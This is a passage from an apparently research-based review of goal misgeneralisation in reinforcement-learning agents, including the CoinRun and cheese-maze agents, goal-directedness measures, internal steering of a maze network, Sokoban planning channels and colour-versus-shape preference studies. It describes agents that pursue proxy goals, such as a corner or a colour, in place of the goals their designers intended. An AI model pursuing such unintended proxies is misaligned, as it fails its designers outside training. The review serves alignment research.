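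Shah and colleagues' definition is hard to apply here for a different reason. If the policy's network receives an image that includes the lamp, a little tuning could probably teach it to press "left" when the lamp is on the left. Its actual behaviour is a perfect way of reaching the right-hand end. Whether this is goal misgeneralisation then depends on whether walking down an empty corridor is a "non-trivial" task, a term Shah and colleagues don't define.

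Calling the policy a device wouldn't mean that it had lost its skill, since it walks down the corridor exactly as it did in training. In Langosco and colleagues' gridworld, the only device-like path was a random one, so "not an agent" and "incompetent" amounted to the same thing. In the corridor, a policy can be a reflex and still be competent, and neither a wrong goal nor a lost skill describes such a policy well.

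A harder environment gives better evidence of a goal. Suppose two walls block the corridor, and the way round is above one and below the other. Both walls look the same from directly in front. A table of simple reactions can't produce both detours without mistakes, because it would need two different entries for the same situation, whereas the goal of reaching the right-hand end predicts both. In general, the evidence for a goal comes from seeing a system act differently in similar-looking situations, with each action serving the same end.

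This is one reason why obstacles matter in the experiments. The CoinRun agent ran straight through a passable end wall, which makes its movement to the right look rather like a reflex, but it also had to time its jumps and get past hazards in levels it had never seen. A reflex explanation could still work, because a device that saw the whole screen might have a suitable reaction to every hazard, and in a sense the trained network is such a device. But for a network with a very large number of internal values, a list of reactions probably doesn't predict new behaviour as simply as "get as far right as possible" does.

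### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, have long known that several rewards usually fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues draw on a distinction that Amin and Singh made in 2016 between two kinds of this ambiguity. One kind, representational unidentifiability, arises because different reward functions can rank all policies in the same way. For example, a reward of 10 for reaching the lamp leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 1, in any corridor. No experiment can distinguish these two rewards, but the difference doesn't matter for most purposes.

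Experimental unidentifiability is the kind that matters for goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards whose optimal behaviours differ in another environment, such as a reward for reaching the lamp and one for reaching the right-hand end of the corridor.

Knowing an agent's goal fully is not always enough to predict its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that makes the best decisions according to its own model of the world. They prove that even if an observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, the agent's behaviour in one environment may only partly determine its choices in another.

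Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how often each treatment succeeds among its usual patients and how success correlates with blood pressure. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain value. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of how treatment, blood pressure and success are related. Both match everything the system has observed, but they differ for the new patients. The first implies that treatment A works in 20% of cases and treatment B in 80%, while the second implies 80% for A and 40% for B. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't tell which treatment it will choose. The uncertainty is usually smaller if the new situation was already common in training.

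A false belief is a rival explanation for the results of zero-shot tests. If an agent goes to where the lamp used to be, its goal may be to reach that place, or its goal may be to reach the lamp and it wrongly "believes" that the lamp is still there. The reward is equally low in both cases, and the agent mixture will fit both paths equally well. The belief explanation is less natural when the agent can see the whole corridor, but it would be a serious candidate for an agent with a memory or a narrow field of vision. The remedies might also differ, since better information would help an agent with a false belief but not one with the wrong goal.

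### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), indicates how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For the kind of environment used in these experiments, the formula is:

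MEG = maximum over β of the average of Σ [ln P(action | situation, β) − ln(1/k)]

The sum runs over all the system's decisions, k is the number of available actions, and the average is over the system's own behaviour. P(action | situation, β) is the probability that an imaginary system would take that action if it pursued the goal with competence β and was otherwise as random as possible. At β = 0 the imaginary system ignores the goal, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. The calculation uses whichever β best predicts the real system, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed to some extent.

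MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that finds cheese on its left or its right and makes one move. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. So does one that always avoids it, because under this measure, reliable avoidance counts as equally strong evidence that the cheese matters.

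MEG doesn't show whether always pressing "right" is a goal or a reflex. For the goal of being in cell 6 after four moves, the corridor policy scores 4 × ln 3, or about 4.4, the highest possible value. The agents-and-devices calculation favoured a reflex for the same four presses. The results differ because MEG compares the goal with random guessing, while Orseau and colleagues compare it with a table of reactions, and the table "always press right" predicts these presses very well.

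The measure does capture the idea that success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. In a small gridworld with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues took policies that were optimal for reaching a goal area and made the area larger. MEG fell from 37.8 with a goal of one square to 16.8 with three, because many more policies would have done well, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When they instead searched for the goal that best explained each policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest part of the area and so behaved as if only those squares were the goal.

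Imperfect policies scored much lower. One that made a tenth of its moves at random scored only 2.4 for the environment's real reward, although a search over other possible goals still gave 26.1. So a low score for a particular goal is poor evidence that an agent has no goal. This matters because all trained agents make mistakes.

MacDermott and colleagues list several other limits. Calculating MEG requires running various policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour are not enough. The calculation may also be infeasible in large environments. The result depends on which outcomes the experimenter considers. If a system's own actions count as outcomes, any policy that never varies its response to a situation gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as with the bottle cap. If the experimenter overlooks the outcome the system is pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low.

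MEG's most serious limit for studying goal misgeneralisation is that it describes behaviour in only one environment. A goal that perfectly predicts an agent's behaviour in training may predict nothing after a distribution shift. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals could be distinguished from spurious ones by whether they keep predicting behaviour when someone intervenes in the environment. They left this to future work, but experimenters essentially do it informally when they move a coin.

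Later researchers have tried to measure how fully a model pursues a goal separately from how skilled it is. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a language model's performance on a task with the performance it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means that the model used them fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A model that measures blocks poorly can score 1 for building a mediocre tower if its skills didn't allow a better one. This resembles Shah and colleagues' criterion, but gives a number instead of a yes or no. Because the experimenter sets the task, a low score would show that the model isn't making full use of its skills for that task, but not what it pursues instead.

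*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses mistaken beliefs by assessing an agent's actions against its internal representation of its surroundings as well as against the facts. In principle, this could distinguish an agent whose goal is the wrong square from one that has the right goal but is mistaken about where that square is. The method requires access to the network's internals and a reliable way of reading beliefs from them.

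Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. In their view, a measure such as MEG shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. They ask what it would mean for the mouse to have the goal of eating the cheese, whether any cheese would do or only this piece, and whether the mouse would still go for it if it could eat it only later. Each answer describes a slightly different goal, and there is no natural point at which to stop refining the description. They add that the calculations become intractable once several agents respond to one another. Langosco and colleagues concede that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into their own framework either.

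The corridor calculation supports Rajcic and Søgaard on the main point, because its result changed with the list of candidate goals. Their objection is weaker against the narrower claim that one stated goal predicts an agent's behaviour better than another after a particular change. Most experiments on goal misgeneralisation test only this narrower claim, for example by offering an agent two objects and counting how often it chooses each. Such a test doesn't require a complete list of goals or a general theory of agency.

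## The maze agent: the corner or the cheese, seen from outside and inside

In their first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would go to an object or to the place where the object used to be. They used the Procgen game Maze, in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese placed at random. For training, they changed the game so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner, and gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

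This design avoids one difficulty of CoinRun, where an agent often touches the coin by accident on its way across the level. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and an agent that walks straight to the corner reaches the cheese only if it lies on that route. The agent also needs skill to reach the corner, because the walls differ from maze to maze.

### A larger region for the cheese

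Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region at the top right, a set-up that later work on training methods reused. The region's side ranged from 1 to 16 squares, on a grid of 25 by 25. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because location had become an imperfect guide to the cheese.

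The result is less surprising given how little reward the agent would lose in training by heading for the corner. With a region of five by five squares, an agent that went to the corner square and stopped there would usually miss the cheese, so it can't have learned only that. But an agent that headed for the top right, and turned towards the cheese once the cheese was near, would find it in almost every training maze after a short detour. A delay of ten steps reduces the value of the reward by only about 1% in Langosco and colleagues' training, so there was little pressure to learn anything better.

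The size of the region is also an imperfect measure of how varied the training was, because the mazes themselves vary in size. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which examined these agents, reports that some mazes fill only part of the grid and that the smallest are three by three squares. In a maze no larger than the region, the cheese could be anywhere. A larger region therefore also meant more small mazes in which the corner did not indicate where the cheese was, and these may account for part of the improvement.

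### When does the agent go to the cheese?

Mini and colleagues mainly studied the agent trained with the five-by-five region. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and looked in each for the "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. They discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese inside the five-by-five region, which left 5,239.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. This well-known example of goal misgeneralisation therefore usually did what its designers wanted, even when the cheese was outside the region where it had been placed in training. The agents trained with regions of size 1 and 2, however, never pursued cheese outside the top-right five-by-five squares.

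To find out what the outcome depended on, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Three features of the maze had stable effects:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

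The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. The formula predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent gets the cheese. Most of the gain came from the cheese's distance to the corner. Removing that feature lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

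The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a surprising predictor, because the walls determine how far the agent has to walk. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it, but the evidence is thin. When they repeated the regression on 13 agents trained with regions from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each, this distance had no weight for three agents and a slightly positive weight for another, whereas the other two features had negative weights for all 13. Even agents trained with large regions were therefore less likely to reach cheese far from the corner, which agrees with Langosco and colleagues' result.

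Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The regression shows that the outcome isn't arbitrary, but a single rule could produce the same pattern, for example if the cheese attracted the agent less the farther away it was, while the corner attracted it equally from everywhere. The agent might also recognise cheese less reliably in unfamiliar places.

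In some mazes the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner, and in one of Mini and colleagues' examples it settled towards the bottom right. The regression predicts only whether the agent got the cheese, so the failures may reflect some lost skill as well as the wrong goal.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and processes the picture of the maze in layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids of numbers. The grids are called channels, and the numbers are called activations. Each activation responds to one part of the picture, so a channel resembles a map of where some pattern occurs. Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations. They inspected these channels for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 whose high activations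 moved with the cheese.

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Mini and colleagues therefore ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap shouldn't affect the agent's behaviour when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the positions differ, the agent should behave as though the cheese were at its position in the other maze.

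Over 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed, but in only 11% when they matched. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

Mini and colleagues also averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes. The change was 1.26% when the replacement came from a random maze and 0.88% when it came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, so about 70% of the effect remained when the cheese positions matched. For 11 other channels, chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60% respectively. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the cheese's position made less difference than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese. However, an average over all squares could hide large changes at the few squares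 that determine the agent's route.

### Moving the target inside the network

Mini and colleagues next edited the activations by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5 and left the picture of the maze unchanged. The agent often walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for targets far from the route to the corner.

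To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted each free square in turn. For each target, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route, which gives a typical probability per move. In 13-by-13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

These figures are not success rates. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete the route without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time (0.647^10). At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. The actual probabilities differ greatly between targets, and an agent can still arrive after a wrong move. The edit accounts for only part of each figure, because the unedited agent already tends to walk towards squares on the way to the corner. But Mini and colleagues found that editing made the agent more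 likely to reach a target at any distance from the route to the corner.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that Mini and colleagues had not found.

They also steered the agent by adding or subtracting differences between activations. To make a "cheese vector", they ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares, across 100 mazes. Adding it had no effect. They made a "top-right vector" similarly, by comparing a maze with a version altered so that a path led to the extreme top right. Adding that vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make it less likely.

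### What the inside adds

As with the coin, watching an agent pass the cheese doesn't show whether the agent detected it. However, the channels mark the cheese's position in many parts of the maze, including places where the agent often ignores it. So the network represents the intended target, but something else has more influence on the agent's path.

The CoinRun agent seems to be different, since Trinh and colleagues found no sign that its internal activity represented the coin. This may be because the coin never moved during training, so the agent had no need to locate it, while the maze agent had to find the cheese within a five-by-five region. If that is right, the agent from the original maze experiment, whose cheese was always in the corner, may not represent cheese in this way either. Mini and colleagues focused their internal tests on the five-by-five agent, so their results don't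 show whether it does.

As with the flight-booking assistant, the difference affects how hard the agent is to fix, because one that already tracks the intended target might need only a little more training.

Researchers can also intervene more precisely by looking inside the network. The regression found only correlations, and mazes with the cheese far from the corner may differ from others in several ways. Moving the cheese in a fixed maze is a proper intervention, but it changes the picture and therefore everything the network calculates from it. Editing a channel changes one internal signal while the picture stays the same, so any change in behaviour must come from that signal. By comparison, the attribution maps of the CoinRun critic showed only what its estimate was sensitive to.

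However, the 11 channels track the cheese, the goal that the agent neglects. Mini and colleagues found no such channels for the corner. They could push the agent towards the corner with the top-right vector, but what normally draws it there remains unexplained.

### Does steering reveal a goal?

Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the channels may only encode where the cheese is, while later layers determine how the agent responds. In that case, the edit gives the agent a false belief about the cheese's location and leaves its goal unchanged.

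The corridor with the lamp shows why successfully steering an agent isn't enough to identify its goal. Suppose two agents each have an internal signal for the lamp's position, but one seeks lamps and the other avoids them. If an experimenter edits the signal to indicate cell 2, the first agent goes to cell 2 and the second keeps away from it. The edit steers both agents and the signal means the same thing in both, but their goals are opposite because the goal depends on how the rest of the network uses the signal.

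Several of Mini and colleagues' results fit the belief interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that the vector encodes the presence of cheese at a particular location, not a general desire for cheese. If it encoded the strength of a desire, adding it should have made the agent pursue cheese more often. It didn't, even though the agent ignored the cheese in many mazes and so could have pursued it more. This isn't conclusive, because the signal was perhaps already as strong as the later layers could use.

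The edits still give causal evidence that the agent tends to approach cheese, which the position signal alone would not. After the change to channel 55, the agent found its way around walls to the new target, so the rest of the network must be able to use whatever the channel marks as a destination.

An experimenter would need a different edit to separate the agent's goal from its beliefs. They could put two objects in a maze and look for an edit that switches which one the agent pursues while the network still represents both positions correctly. A false belief about where the objects are could not explain that switch.

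Rajcic and Søgaard raise more general objections to reading goals from a network's internals. Different networks, or different parts of one network, may implement the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the agent's surroundings. In their example, a mouse has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The example applies to the maze agent because moving the cheese can't show whether a channel tracks cheese or anything yellow.

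They support the first objection with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but this classifier did no better than chance. The result is a reason not to expect each goal to have one recognisable code across networks. It is less relevant to the method of Mini and colleagues, who examined the activations of a single network while it was acting and changed them to check their effect.

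### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Work on the puzzle game Sokoban gives a clearer case of an internal feature that steers an agent without being its goal. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent without a built-in model of the game had learned to plan.

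Bush and colleagues used linear probes, classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of a network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where. Both did far better than probes that received only the game board, so the network's activations contained information about the agent's future moves. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five turns before moving, as expected if it was improving a plan.

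Bush and colleagues then edited these plans in levels designed with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along that route, and a vector pointing towards the long route at its start. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, alongside those for random vectors of similar size.

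| What the edit changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | From probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | From probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often for the agent's own route, and their success varied widely between sets. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can deter the agent. The probes' vectors were much more reliable, which supports the claim that the agent acts on the plans the probes found.

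In every successful case, the edit changed the agent's route, but the agent still pursued the same goal and pushed all the boxes onto the targets. An internal feature can therefore control behaviour almost completely and still represent only a means to an end. To call a feature a goal, a researcher also has to show that editing it changes the outcome the agent reaches. The maze edits pass this test, but they would also pass it if they only gave the agent a false belief about the cheese.

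Plans also appear in the activations of language models that act on grids. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that activations encode longer plans before the model reasons than afterwards, when they encode more about the next action. A probe's results can therefore depend on when the researcher records the activations.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, were able to read a similar Sokoban network's plan directly from individual channels. They identified 59 "path channels" that mark future moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

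Editing the path channels for the agent's own movement made the agent take a chosen alternative move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for an edit based on a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well while partly missing what causes it.

Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers extend the agent's skill. The agent had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they made the connections that extend a planned path 1.4 times as strong. The obstacle had been a limit on how long a path the network could sustain, which is a limit of capability, not of goals.

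Taufeeque and colleagues go further and claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues had described as a network that searches for plans using its own objective. They argue that the path channels resemble a learned value function because, when two paths compete, the network chooses the one with stronger activations. Unlike the training reward, which deducts 0.1 for every move, this value does not reflect the length of a path. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because the network extends paths a few squares at a time, so the shorter one tends to connect a box to a target first. They used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

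The rule "take the path that connects first" is thus a kind of proxy for "take the shortest path", and researchers found it by looking inside the network. The evidence for an internal search is strong. The claim about a learned value is more tentative, because it rests on a resemblance, and Taufeeque and colleagues list several differences from an ordinary value function. The mismatch also affects only the agent's choice of route, and the agent still pushed boxes onto the targets as its designers intended.

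## Colour, shape and training history: which object does the agent choose?

In their first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues made an agent choose between an object and a location. In their second, they removed location as an option and tested which visible feature of an object the agent pursues. They trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. Each object appeared in a random spot in each maze. The gem matches the training object in colour, and the red line matches it in shape.

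The agent chose the gem over the red line 89% of the time (n = 102), although it occasionally got stuck in a corner. This figure excludes mazes where the line lay on the only route to the gem. In those mazes the agent would touch the line whichever object it was heading for. Langosco and colleagues mention no matching exclusion for mazes where the gem lay on the only route to the line, so the figure may slightly overstate the agent's preference for the gem.

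### Is the gem the wrong choice?

In CoinRun, the reward for touching the coin still defines success after the coin has moved. In the maze experiment, the training reward does not determine whether choosing the yellow gem is a success, because it rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line and the test mazes contain no yellow line. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the choice goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. If the designers wanted it to collect yellow things, the same choice would be a success.

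The 89% therefore measures the inductive bias of this network and training algorithm, rather than how often the agent fails. That is still useful to know, because designers usually have one of the two goals in mind, and this kind of training gives the agent no information about which. Designers could provide that information by adding mazes where a red line earns the reward and a yellow gem doesn't.

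### What the agent could see

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) set out to explain why the agent preferred the gem. They found that the original code draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. Objects that remained visible took up one to four coloured pixels.

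This weakens the original result considerably. Suppose the two objects vanish independently of each other, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever it can see. It would see both objects in 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. If it reached each object equally often when it saw both or neither, it would end up at the gem 65% of the time. The observed 89% is 24 percentage points above that baseline, compared with 39 points above a baseline of 50%.

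Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. Every maze was five by five squares, so the shapes stayed visible after shrinking, and no maze had dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours, since the original line and gem were slightly different yellows. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

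They measured preference and skill separately. Preference was the share of test episodes in which the agent reached a given object first. Skill was the average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. As in CoinRun, they used an invisible object to estimate accidental contacts. Agents heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so a preference score of 80% already counts as a full preference.

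### Three colour channels

The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Most kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents unexpectedly preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

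Their explanation starts from how a computer stores a picture. The network receives three separate grids of brightness values, for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Bright line | Bright line | Nothing |
| Red line | Bright line | Nothing | Nothing |
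| Green line | Nothing | Bright line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Bright gem | Bright gem | Nothing |

A network can earn full reward by finding the yellow line in the red channel alone, in the green channel alone, or in both, and nothing in training favours one of these solutions. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies on the red channel goes to the gem because it can't see the line. An agent that relies on the green channel goes to the line, which looks exactly the same to it as the training object.

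To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and made each choose between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the explanation is right, agents that favoured the green line should also have favoured the yellow gem over the red line. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), which was less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected.

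The colour channels can't fully explain the agent's choice, because the yellow gem and the green line are equally bright in the green channel. An agent that responded only to that brightness would have no reason to prefer the line. Shape also seems to matter once the agent can see both objects. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as though it had learned the shape first and the colour second.

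Another result does not fit this explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only the red channel shows the object. They then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line is identical to the training object in the red channel, so every agent should have chosen it, but the agents split about evenly between the two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for the split. They report signs elsewhere that some agents trained on red lines avoid green and blue ones, perhaps treating them as walls. A yellow line also contains green, so the same avoidance might explain the split, but nobody has tested this.

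### The same training, a different preference

The random seed alone can change which object an agent prefers. This is troubling for a designer because two agents can go through the same training procedure, reach the training object equally well, and then choose different objects in the same test.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Some agents behaved very unusually. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue, but readily pursued purple lines. Each pair was tested on 1,000 levels, so chance in the test itself can't explain such large deviations.

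Langosco and colleagues reported that their results held across several seeds. A few runs can establish a common behaviour but can't rule out a rare one. If one run in 500 produces an unusual agent, an experimenter needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That is feasible with a five-by-five maze but not with a large model, which developers train once. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also conclude that an explanation of one trained network's behaviour might not hold for the next network produced by the same procedure.

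### From one choice to 276

These tests compare a few hand-picked objects after a single stage of training. Brown and Young wanted to predict a whole set of preferences from an agent's training history, including histories in which the goal changed partway through. They used the eight-by-eight mazes described at the start, with a goal object in a random cell. The object could be black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which makes 12 possible objects.

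The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black objects as a second goal. They left out blue second goals because blue, like red, occupies a single colour channel, so the results for the two colours should mirror each other. This gave 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. For a later part of the study, they also trained agents in mazes with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward, which brought the total to 298.

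The test objects included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 moves.

For an agent trained only on a red cross, just 23 of the 276 pairs include a red cross, so the other 253 have no right answer. They show how the agent's learned behaviour happens to extend to other objects, as the gem and the red line did. Brown and Young therefore use the term "goal generalisation", which covers both good and bad outcomes.

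### Are the preferences coherent?

An agent could behave differently with each pair in a way that no set of goals would explain. It might prefer a red cross to a blue ring, a blue ring to a black plus, and a black plus to a red cross. To check for this, Brown and Young gave every object an Elo score, a rating that chess organisations use to rank players. For a given agent, the probability of choosing object A over object B is then:

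P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

If two objects have equal scores, the agent is equally likely to choose either. If A leads by 200 points, the agent chooses it about 76% of the time, and if A leads by 400 points, about 91%. Brown and Young also entered "neither object" as a competitor and fixed its score at zero, so a positive score means that the agent reaches the object more often than it reaches neither.

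The scores summarise 276 comparisons in 24 numbers, which works only if the comparisons are consistent with one another. Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of pairs, excluding those in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. If each preference had been random and independent of the others, only about half the predictions would have been right.

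The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes are mostly consistent, although an agent trained to reach one object never had to rank the others. This is good evidence against one kind of capability failure, in which the agent behaves erratically as soon as the objects look unfamiliar.

Consistent scores are weaker evidence of goals in any richer sense. A network that moved towards whatever activated its visual filters most strongly would also produce them, because a stronger response beats a weaker one in every pairing. The test therefore rules out circular preferences but not a visual reflex, though the walls in the way again count against a pure reflex.

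The "neither" outcome is also ambiguous. Brown and Young found that agents typically don't pursue most objects, so the average score is below zero. An agent that wanders for 200 moves past a green circle and a black ring may have lost its skill, or it may have kept the skill but have neither object as its goal. A simple check would be to add the training object to the same maze and see whether the agent goes straight to it.

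### What a second stage of training leaves behind

Brown and Young's two-stage agents did not pursue only the last goal they trained on. To see why, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature, which gives one score for "red", one for "cross" and so on.

Agents kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across all the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in comparable agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place. An agent can therefore perform well on its current task while keeping a preference from an earlier one that can't be detected from the current task.

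When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and hindered learning of the new one. Brown and Young took an agent trained on a red diamond and trained it further on a red cross. Its preference for red grew, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start. This is probably because the agent already went to red things, so it reached the red cross and collected the reward without paying attention to the shape, which left little for further training to correct. The learning curves fit this explanation. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some cases it did not drop, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal.

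The order of the training goals mattered when they shared a feature. The cross shape, in particular, often ended up with a much lower value if it was in the second goal rather than the first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common. They also found that agents whose training goals covered more different features went on to pursue more kinds of object.

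### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then built a small mathematical model of how such preferences form, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the trained networks' 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

It has three ingredients:

- A list φ describes an object with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks.
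- A list w holds the ten numbers that change during training.
- A table S, the saliency matrix, determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects the value of another.

The value of an object is v = φ · Sw. If S is the identity matrix, meaning that all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, v is the value of the object's colour plus the value of its shape. The probability that the agent reaches a lone object, instead of ending with nothing, is e^v / (1 + e^v).

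Simulated training raises the value of the goal, because a higher value means more reward. The model also includes a bonus for keeping behaviour somewhat random, with a weight τ. As v grows, the pull towards randomness grows too, and the two balance when v = 1/τ. Brown and Young show that every step of training changes w in the same direction, S^T φ (S^T is S with its rows and columns swapped). If training in a stage runs until the balance is reached, its whole effect is therefore a single jump:

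w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · S w_old) / ‖S^T φ‖²] × S^T φ

The numerator is the shortfall, which is the target value minus the goal's current value. The rest of the formula divides the shortfall among the goal's features. Geometrically, the jump projects w onto the nearest point where the goal has its target value.

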